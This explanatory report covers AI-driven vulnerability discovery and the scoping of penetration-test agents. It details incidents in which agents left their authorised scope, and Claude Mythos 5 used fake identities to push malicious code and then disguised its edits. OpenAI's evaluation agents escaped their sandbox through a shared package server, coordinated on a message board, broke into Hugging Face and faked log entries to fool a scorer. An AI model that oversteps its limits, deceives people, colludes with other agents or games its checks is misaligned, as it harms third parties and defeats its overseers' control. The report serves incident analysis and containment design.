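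AI has made writing exploits for known flaws much faster. In an Anthropic test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. This is a single result, and an attacker would still have to get the exploit onto a victim's machine. Even so, a company that takes a week to install updates can no longer count on attackers needing longer than that.

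Criminals are using AI in the same way. Google's threat researchers found an attack framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server, next to stolen data. The framework repeatedly compared popular web applications before and after each patch, drafted an exploit when it found a likely flaw, and ran the exploit without human approval. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that it used several frontier models as well as models on the operator's own machines. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

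Another case involved PaperCut, which makes print-management software. Attackers were using two flaws in its servers in late August, before the flaws were disclosed. Defenders used language models to build working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Three days later, a campaign that probably also used language models began hitting hundreds of organisations.

Claude Security's interface does nothing against this kind of attack, because the attacker needs only the public patch and some other capable model. Defenders have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, which Google calls the patch gap. The gap is a particular problem for Chrome because its source code is public, and a fix can appear there weeks before it reaches most users. Google may keep the bug report private until a majority of users have updated (Google, 2026), but anyone can read the changed code.

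Google is therefore moving Chrome to a major release every two weeks with weekly security updates, and it is testing two security releases a week. It can triage, fix, test and release a patch in one or two days, but the browser still has to restart before the patch takes effect. Google is working on replacing parts of the browser while it runs so that most updates won't need a restart. Hospitals and other organisations that must test updates before installing them will still take longer.

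### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

Companies advertise counts of candidate, confirmed, or patched flaws as evidence that AI is helping defenders, but these counts measure very different things. A candidate flaw is a possible flaw that a model has flagged, a confirmed flaw is one that someone has verified, and a patched flaw is one for which the maintainers have released a fix. Almost nobody counts how many users have installed the fix, even though it protects only those who have.

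Anthropic's figures for open-source software are the most detailed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals for May. Readers can compare these with Anthropic's own totals for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
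| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside firms had confirmed 94% of the models' findings that they had reviewed. But maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of the candidate flaws had led to a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms.

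Codex Security's totals look far larger. By June it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and OpenAI counted over 500,000 findings as fixed, using an automated judgement. People had marked a little over 70,000 findings as fixed, which is the better number to quote.

The Defense Factory's results show why raw findings are a poor measure. OpenAI identified 37% of them as duplicates and reproduced only 19.5% in a running system. Some of the rest may be real, since the test environments were hard to set up. Later checks also found that the patches engineers had accepted did not always match the fixes running on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* cautions that an issue recorded as complete does not prove that a verified fix is in use.

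Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined, and another 327 in version 152. These totals include bugs that outside researchers reported, so Big Sleep and CodeMender do not account for all of them. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Using advanced AI to fix critical software vulnerabilities*, counted 72 CodeMender fixes to other people's open-source projects over six months.

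### Whether maintainers can keep up

Chrome's experience suggests that bug fixing can keep up with bug finding when one company owns the code, pays the engineers and uses AI for both jobs. By March, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Google automated much of the sorting, which had taken a person from five minutes to more than half an hour per report. Its models now also draft fixes for most vulnerabilities.

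Open-source projects rarely have those resources. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. These small teams have to read each report, test the patch and make sure it doesn't break anything for users. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and that serious bugs took about two weeks to fix on average.

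By Anthropic's totals, the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458 between May and November. Maintainers received about 150 new reports a week and patched about 23. The share of reported flaws that had been patched still doubled, from 6% to 12%. The comparison is rough, because the November total covers more projects and more Claude models, and maintainers have had little time to fix the flaws reported most recently.

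Reports that come with a tested patch seem to lead to fixes more often. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, security engineers remove duplicates and check both the flaw and the fix before a maintainer sees either. One of the first participants was curl, which had closed its bug bounty after a flood of AI-written reports. Across 65 projects, OpenAI's latest count is 1,885 issues identified, 661 patches produced and 458 accepted. Maintainers have accepted 69% of the patches, and the accepted patches equal 24% of the issues, about twice the share in Anthropic's programme. The projects chose to take part and received help, so their willingness may explain the better result as much as the patches do.

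Google and other companies have also given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. A newer group, Akrites, is setting up a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports and a response team to help with them. The clearinghouse should spare maintainers some duplicate reports as more companies scan the same code.

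## Limiting an agent to authorised targets

Unlike a service that delivers patches, a penetration test can't keep its agent away from live systems, because it has to show whether an intruder could get into the system as it actually runs. The firm testing the photo website needs an agent that will attack, so it has to control which machines the agent attacks.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) explain in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that older tools were fairly easy to limit to authorised targets. With Metasploit, a widely used program for delivering exploits, the operator picks the target and the program draws on a fixed collection of methods. An agent, by contrast, works out its own route to a goal, which can lead it to machines the operator never considered. A target allowlist is meant to keep the agent away from such machines without the operator having to foresee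 each one.

### Turning permission into a list

Before a test, the owner and the testing firm set out what is permitted in a written scope, which names the systems, the methods the testers may use, the dates and hours, and someone to call if a system fails. The scope gives little protection if the person who signed it had no right to authorise the test. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the firm Coalfire to test its security, and a county sheriff's office arrested two of the firm's employees inside a courthouse. The state had agreed to the test, but the building belonged to the county. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later.

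A company that sells automated tests online usually can't investigate each signature, so it asks for technical proof that the customer controls the target.

- For a domain, the company issues a random code. The customer adds the code to the domain's DNS records (the public directory that matches names to network addresses) or puts it in a file on the website, and the company then looks for it there.
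- For a cloud account, the customer gives the company permission to list the account's machines, so the list comes from the cloud platform itself.
- For a code repository, the owner installs an app or supplies an access token, as customers of Claude Security do.

Amazon previewed AWS Security Agent, its automated penetration-testing service, in December 2025. In the preview, customers could verify a domain with either a DNS record or a file on the site. Happe and colleagues date the service's commercial release to March 2026.

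Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers run security tests on their own cloud systems without asking first, though Amazon limits this to certain services. The permission covers only the customer's own resources. Microsoft forbids testing anything that belongs to another customer, and Google tells customers to make sure their tests affect only their own projects.

These checks prove only that someone controls a target, not that they own it. A criminal who has taken over a website can put a file on it as easily as its owner can. A DNS record proves control of a domain name but not ownership of the machine it points to. The proof also goes out of date, because companies sell domains and cloud platforms reassign network addresses to other customers. A careful provider therefore repeats the check before each test and lets the permission expire with the contract.

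The resulting allowlist should block access to every system not on it. A list of forbidden systems can't work on the open internet, because nobody can list every unauthorised system in advance.

### Three places to enforce the list

The operator can write the list of authorised targets into the prompt. This takes a minute, and the prompt can also include instructions that are hard to put into code, such as "stop if you find customer records". But only the model's own judgement then prevents the agent from attacking the wrong machine.

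The tool that sends the traffic can also enforce the list of authorised targets. When the model asks to open a page, ordinary code in the scaffolding checks the address against the list before sending the request. An out-of-scope request therefore fails even if the model has misunderstood the scope. Because the tool handles the whole request, it can treat viewing a page differently from trying to log in. However, it controls only the traffic that passes through it, and testing agents often have a command line from which they can run other programs.

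A firewall outside the agent's machine covers those programs too, because it drops any connection to an unlisted address, whichever program opened it. But when traffic is encrypted, the firewall can read only the address and sometimes the name of the site, not what the agent is doing there.

Happe and colleagues favour building authorisation into a testing agent's design over leaving it to the operator's intentions. They also recommend fail-safe defaults, so that the agent can't carry out a harmful operation until a human has explicitly authorised it. They point out that human approval protects only against accidents, because a criminal operator can approve an attack on someone who never consented.

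### A web shop with three complications

Suppose the testing firm's next client is an online lamp shop. The owner signs a scope covering the shop's website and proves control of the domain with a DNS record. Three things complicate the test. The checkout redirects customers to a payment provider. The shop rents space on a server that also hosts a dentist's booking site at the same network address. And the shop has left exposed a backup file containing the password to a supplier's stock system.

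The owner has not authorised any of the three, and could not have done so alone. The table shows what happens if the agent tries to go further when only one form of enforcement is in place.

| What the agent tries | List in the prompt | List in the tool | List in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the redirect and probe the payment provider | Permitted | Refused, if the tool checks every redirect | Refused |
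| Attack the dentist's site from outside | Permitted | Refused, because the name is different | Permitted, because the address is the same |
| Log in to the supplier's system with the password | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| Break into the shop's server, then reach the dentist's files or the supplier from there | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

"Permitted" in the prompt column means nothing outside the model would stop the action. A well-behaved model may well follow the prompt, which is the only one of the three where the model can be given the reason the supplier is off limits.

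The shop's checkout page is on the authorised list, but it redirects to the payment provider, and a tool that checks only the first address and follows redirects automatically would arrive there without a second check. A tool can protect the dentist's site, which shares a machine with the shop's, better than a network firewall that filters only by address, because the tool can compare the name in each request with the list and the firewall can't tell the two sites apart.

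The last row is the hardest case. Once the agent controls the shop's server, its commands travel to the shop, which is on every list, and the server then makes the forbidden connection. The testing firm can tell the agent to stop as soon as it gets in, or the shop can restrict outgoing traffic from its own server. The cleanest solution is to test a copy of the shop on a separate machine, with invented customers and no working passwords. However, a copy might not have the same mistakes as the original, and the exposed backup file is the sort of mistake a copy would leave out.

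Strict limits also rule out some testing that would be useful to the shop. Flaws in the handover to the payment provider could let someone buy a lamp without paying, and an agent that can't follow the redirect may miss them. Payment providers commonly offer a test mode for this purpose, which the firm can add to the list if the provider's terms allow it. Leaving the password untried loses almost nothing, because the agent can report where it found the password and the owner can have it changed.

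### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI learned how much these limits matter when it tested agents with almost no restriction on where they could send traffic. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two test ranges, in which the agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines separate from its other systems. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on, partly so that the agents could download tools.

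AISI did not tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It explained that these instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers and users intend.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in a single run. Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, leaving its scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

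In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found the messages and used the accounts.

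A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed. But paid tests can create similar pressure. If the lamp shop is well defended, the correct result is that the agent found no way in, and a testing firm should make clear that it will accept that answer.

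### Telling the model that the target is real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so the attack may have been an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility for AISI by replaying the worst run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary of the work so far. The researchers edited that summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated a fake result for every command, so the replays could not affect real people.

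They added up to 16 corrections to the summary. Some corrections removed grounds for suspecting a simulation, for example by noting that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise. Others stated outright that the accounts were outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 continued in every sample, even with all 16 corrections in place. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

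The model's answers to direct questions changed much sooner. After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It therefore often attacked when, if asked, it would have said the attack was wrong. A firm would learn little about what an agent will do by asking it about its scope before a test.

A direct order had far more effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the agent's own summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples. A real operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where it might work better.

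Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the project had to be part of the exercise because it contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers keep such a file. It also argued that a designed exercise must have a way in, and that this was the only one it had found. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the model made more such arguments as the attack went on.

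Other models had the same problem to different degrees. In 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for the other four models. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, whereas Claude Opus 5 and several other models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

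The low rates of the newest models are hard to interpret because these models more often recognised that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra had a high rate, but it might act differently on a real network, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic and AISI published their analyses on the same day in October. Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic had separately investigated three other incidents during cyber tests and found two recurring faults in its models. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, which Anthropic defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in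 the narrow pursuit of a task.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls as well as in the model, paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 in its 100 scenarios was 0.3%. These results are too far apart for either to be a safe estimate of how often the model would leave its scope in ordinary work.

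According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. If training made the difference, a limit written in the prompt is now more reliable than it was in July, but if awareness did, the limit may fail when the agent decides that the work is real.

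### How far to trust a written limit

Written limits have some effect, since one blunt order stopped most of the attacks that 16 statements of fact had failed to stop. Prompt writers should therefore state the prohibition itself. If a prompt says "do not log in to the supplier's system", the model doesn't have to infer that rule from a fact such as "the supplier is a real company".

Three failures in 25 is still a lot. If each run independently carried that 12% risk, ten runs would have a 72% chance of at least one attack (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The sample is small, and the situation was extreme because the agent was already attacking when it received the order. Even a much lower rate would be hard to accept when the victim is a stranger.

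Models can also infer permission from wording that doesn't give it. In the 100 scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues saw models treat a routine message to continue the task as approval for an attack. In the replays, Mythos 5 occasionally argued that the maintainer was a permitted target, partly because the list of excluded systems did not mention them. A tool or firewall that enforces an allowlist permits only the listed targets, however the model interprets the operator's wording.

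AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent agents from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding finer network controls to its ranges. A network rule that allows all of GitHub would let an agent download testing tools, but it would also let the agent contact people, as Mythos 5 did when it approached the maintainer there. A tool that only fetches files, or a local copy of the software the agent needs, would give it the software without letting it post anything.

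### What the law counts as permission

Computer-crime law in the United States and Britain also depends on authorisation. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, databases or other areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by using permitted access for a bad purpose.

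Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is. The basic offence also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. The lamp shop's owner can consent to an attack on the shop's website, but the payment provider and the supplier have to consent for their own systems. An attack on the shared server itself would probably need the hosting company's agreement. An agent that finds the supplier's password still needs the supplier's consent to use it.

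Security researchers often look for flaws without the system owner's permission. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing that aims to find or fix a flaw, provided the testing is designed to avoid harm and the results are used mainly to improve security. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a system's owner from suing. A researcher who releases an agent restrained only by a prompt onto live systems might also struggle to show that the work was designed to avoid harm.

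Parliament passed the British Act without a defence for good-faith research, so researchers have had to rely on consent or prosecutors' discretion. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at adding one.

Governments have also tried to control the tools. Happe and colleagues describe a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, that added intrusion software to the control list. Researchers and companies objected that the change would obstruct routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to apply the change as written, and its scope was later narrowed to allow ordinary security work.

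### Who answers when an agent leaves its scope

If a person directs an agent at a stranger's system, prosecutors can treat the agent like any other tool and charge the person. If the agent breaks in without being directed to, criminal charges would be difficult to prove under either Act, because the agent can't be a defendant and its operator may have neither intended the access nor known about it. The victim's more realistic option is then a civil claim against whoever failed to prevent the break-in.

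Several parties could have prevented it. Happe and colleagues argue that agents spread responsibility among the user who starts the test, the company that built the tool, the developer of the model and others. In this case, AISI opened the network and misconfigured some of the tasks, while Anthropic trained the model, which invented the fake identities without anyone at either organisation telling it to. The Record reported that the incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had raised questions about liability.

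Contracts settle some of this between the companies involved. But they don't bind the dentist whose site shares the lamp shop's server, because the dentist has signed no contract with the testing firm or the model's developer.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A claim based on foreseeability depends on what a company should have expected and guarded against, so it can succeed even if nobody at the company wanted the agents to break in.

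No court has yet ruled on that argument. If a court accepts it, published accounts such as AISI's will make it harder for the next operator to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to ignore its instructions. A ruling against OpenAI may still not settle the lamp shop's question of how to divide the blame between a developer and a customer who runs the developer's model, because OpenAI both built the agents and ran them.

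## Test ranges and how they have failed

A testing firm needs an allowlist because its client's machines sit next to other people's. In a test range, every machine belongs to the tester, so an agent can attack the wrong one without harming anyone else, but only while it stays inside the range. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

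### What a range contains

A range built around the photo website would have a copy of the site running the flawed image library, and perhaps a second machine with a database of invented customers. The designer puts a flag, a piece of arbitrary data, where an agent can read it only after breaking in. A scoring program compares the agent's answer with the real flag. After each run the operator deletes the machines and restores them from a saved copy, so the next agent can't use a back door the last one left.

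Ranges differ in how closely they resemble the real world, and their scores depend on which defences the designer left out. AISI's Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved, simulates a whole company network but has no security team watching it. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software. GPT-6 Astra built an exploit there for the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the layer that confines web pages, so the exploit alone would not take over a browser in ordinary use.

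Evaluators usually also switch off the developer's safeguards, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who got past them. With the classifiers on, the test would mostly measure the classifiers. The range therefore has to contain the agent without help from any other restraint.

Those walls consist of a container or virtual machine, which separates the agent from the computer underneath, and network rules, which limit what it can contact. A container shares the core of that computer's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own and is harder to escape.

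Sealing a test range completely is inconvenient, because an agent writing exploits needs compilers, debuggers and code libraries, and the designer can't predict all of them. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI handled this with an internal package server running JFrog's Artifactory. Agents had no direct route to the public sites that distribute software, so they requested packages from the server, which fetched them from those sites and kept copies. Some other research tasks also had filtered access to the web.

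### The ExploitGym evaluation

The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent receives a proof of vulnerability and must produce a working exploit, one that runs code the agent has no right to run. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that academics at four institutions built the benchmark, and that its targets include the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The best model in the published results, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

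Some of the tasks have no solution, because the vulnerability can crash the program but can't lead to control of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the benchmark's designers put the share at roughly 30–40%. OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22%, that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Both figures can be right if models sometimes captured a flag through a flaw other than the intended one, since OpenAI's scoring did not check which flaw they used.

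### Warnings from May to early July

The behaviour started in training, two months before the break-in. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, wrote a note there for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found such notes and added their own, using the package server as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

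By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. An internal team at OpenAI noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access around that time. On May 26, agents in an unrelated project that had web access found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Investigating staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until July 4, when the agents' traffic overloaded the server and took it down.

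This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the shared login, blocked the known weak points and reported the flaw to JFrog. They also rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. OpenAI writes that some staff had seen the board in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it. They treated the outage as a security fault in one server, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

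### From the package server to Hugging Face

The repairs blocked the agents' first attempts to get out. But shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public web page through the rebuilt server. The earliest runs in METR's data had started about three hours earlier.

That afternoon an agent found that it could create folders on the server. Several hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it put a request for help in a folder's name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages through folder names.

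On July 9 agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open on the internet. They used the application as a base from then on, but did not break into Modal itself. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of those servers, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

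By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and had copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark.

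### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It reports that a combination of signals from the system that sorts its security alerts with language models revealed the break-in. Staff removed the intruder, told the police and published a notice on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Hosted models had blocked their forensic work, so they had used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI's classifiers also hindered METR's investigators until OpenAI switched the classifiers off for the investigation. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

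The day after the notice appeared, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19 an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. While cleaning up on July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them, which was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

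The July 19 alert concerned activity after the attack on Hugging Face, when agents had returned to OpenAI's own network. On July 13, they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator logins. On July 19, agents running on another internal model, from the same family as Astra, found the key where the earlier agents had left it. Agents went on to gain full control of a research cluster.

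| July 19, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents control the machine beneath their container |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The alert worked, but the agents did much of the damage in the five and a half hours before anyone stopped them. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

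### Where the accounts differ

The companies wrote their first statements in a hurry, and some press reports still reflect them. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* repeats a Reuters report that the agents escaped between July 11 and 13 and that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face notified it. Those dates are when agents were inside Hugging Face. They had been on the internet since July 8, and agents in earlier runs had reached it in May. Hugging Face starts its reconstruction on July 9 because it relies on logs recovered from the agents' base on Modal. Its figure of about two and a half days covers only the time inside its own systems, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

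OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on its own network, and OpenAI had also seen several of the earlier stages. But nothing in its later, much fuller report suggests that it noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

The numbers in circulation count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
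|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched on ExploitGym | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board, July 8–13 | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
| Over 70,000 | Messages and files on the board | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 17,600 | Attackers' actions that Hugging Face could recover | Schneier on Security |

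METR found that 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack. Among the 533 agents already on the board when it began, over 90% joined. Some agents refused, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

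The accounts differ most on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI at first wrote the same. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

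OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Any of these agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated, so the attack gained them nothing.

METR's explanation is the best supported, because Hugging Face had only a record of commands to work from. But METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

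METR and OpenAI also appear to contradict each other about the agents' logs. Many agents tried to disguise their actions from the scorer, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained a faked command or result. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both may be right, because a log could accurately record the command an agent appeared to give and the answer that came back, yet still mislead a reader if a different command ran on the machine.

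### An allowed service is part of the wall

On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got Artifactory to make the connection. Artifactory was allowed to connect to the internet, so anyone who controlled its requests could connect through it.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from the internet, from each other and from its internal systems. All three protections depended on the same component, the package server.

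| Agents kept apart from | Intended barrier | What the package server allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Blocked outgoing connections | It fetched outside pages for them |
| Each other | A separate sandbox for each run | They could all write to it and read from it |
| OpenAI's internal systems | Sandbox walls and limited logins | Control of it led to the machine and cluster beneath |

If two barriers each fail in one run in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail together in one run in 10,000. But if those failures all come from a server that both barriers rely on, both fail together in one run in 100, and the second barrier adds no protection. Even the lower rate is worrying when tens of thousands of agents are running, because 20,000 runs would produce about two escapes. If the agents share a message board, one that escapes can tell all the others how to do it.

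This problem extended to detection on July 19, when the agents had access to 956 secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the system meant to detect it, although OpenAI does not report that the agents did so.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls this a classic failure of isolation. Browser makers have long assumed that their sandboxes will eventually break, so they build further layers to limit the damage. OpenAI did not make that assumption when it put models trained to find vulnerabilities next to a shared, networked server. The criticism of the design seems fair, but it gives too little weight to how quickly the agents undid the repairs of July 5 and 6. Closing the known holes in a server usually gives an operator some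 time, but here it gave almost none because the agents could find new holes. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's next release listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

A safer design gives each run its own read-only copy of the packages, loaded before the agent starts, with no server shared between agents. Some agents will then fail because they lack an unusual tool, so the score will understate what the model can do. Evaluators can correct most of this by checking the failures, adding the missing tools and rerunning those tasks.

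### What OpenAI changed

On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed Artifactory from the research environment. Within days it shut down the internal model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

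The permanent changes follow the weaknesses fairly closely:

- High-risk code must run in virtual machines.
- Two independent sets of network controls now apply, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster around it, so that breaking one should leave the other standing.
- High-risk work may not reach the internet even indirectly through another service, apart from a store of cached pages for tasks that need it.
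- OpenAI has removed shared services that might be vulnerable and isolated or restricted others.
- Staff have clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

OpenAI has also greatly extended its monitoring of agents.

Some of this was unfinished when OpenAI described it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said on August 18 that a significant number of research tasks were still on hold until they met the new standard. At the end of August the company was still developing automated attacks on its own defences and a tool to halt evaluations across all its systems. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation and encrypted model files among the steps the company had taken by the model's release.

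Nearly all the evidence that these changes exist comes from OpenAI. METR's agreement with the company excluded both the safeguards and the repairs, and the security firm CrowdStrike's role was to check OpenAI's findings and suggest improvements. The delays are some evidence, since a company wouldn't delay its largest training run just to look careful. A test in which an outside team tried to break out of the new environment would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI has published no such test.

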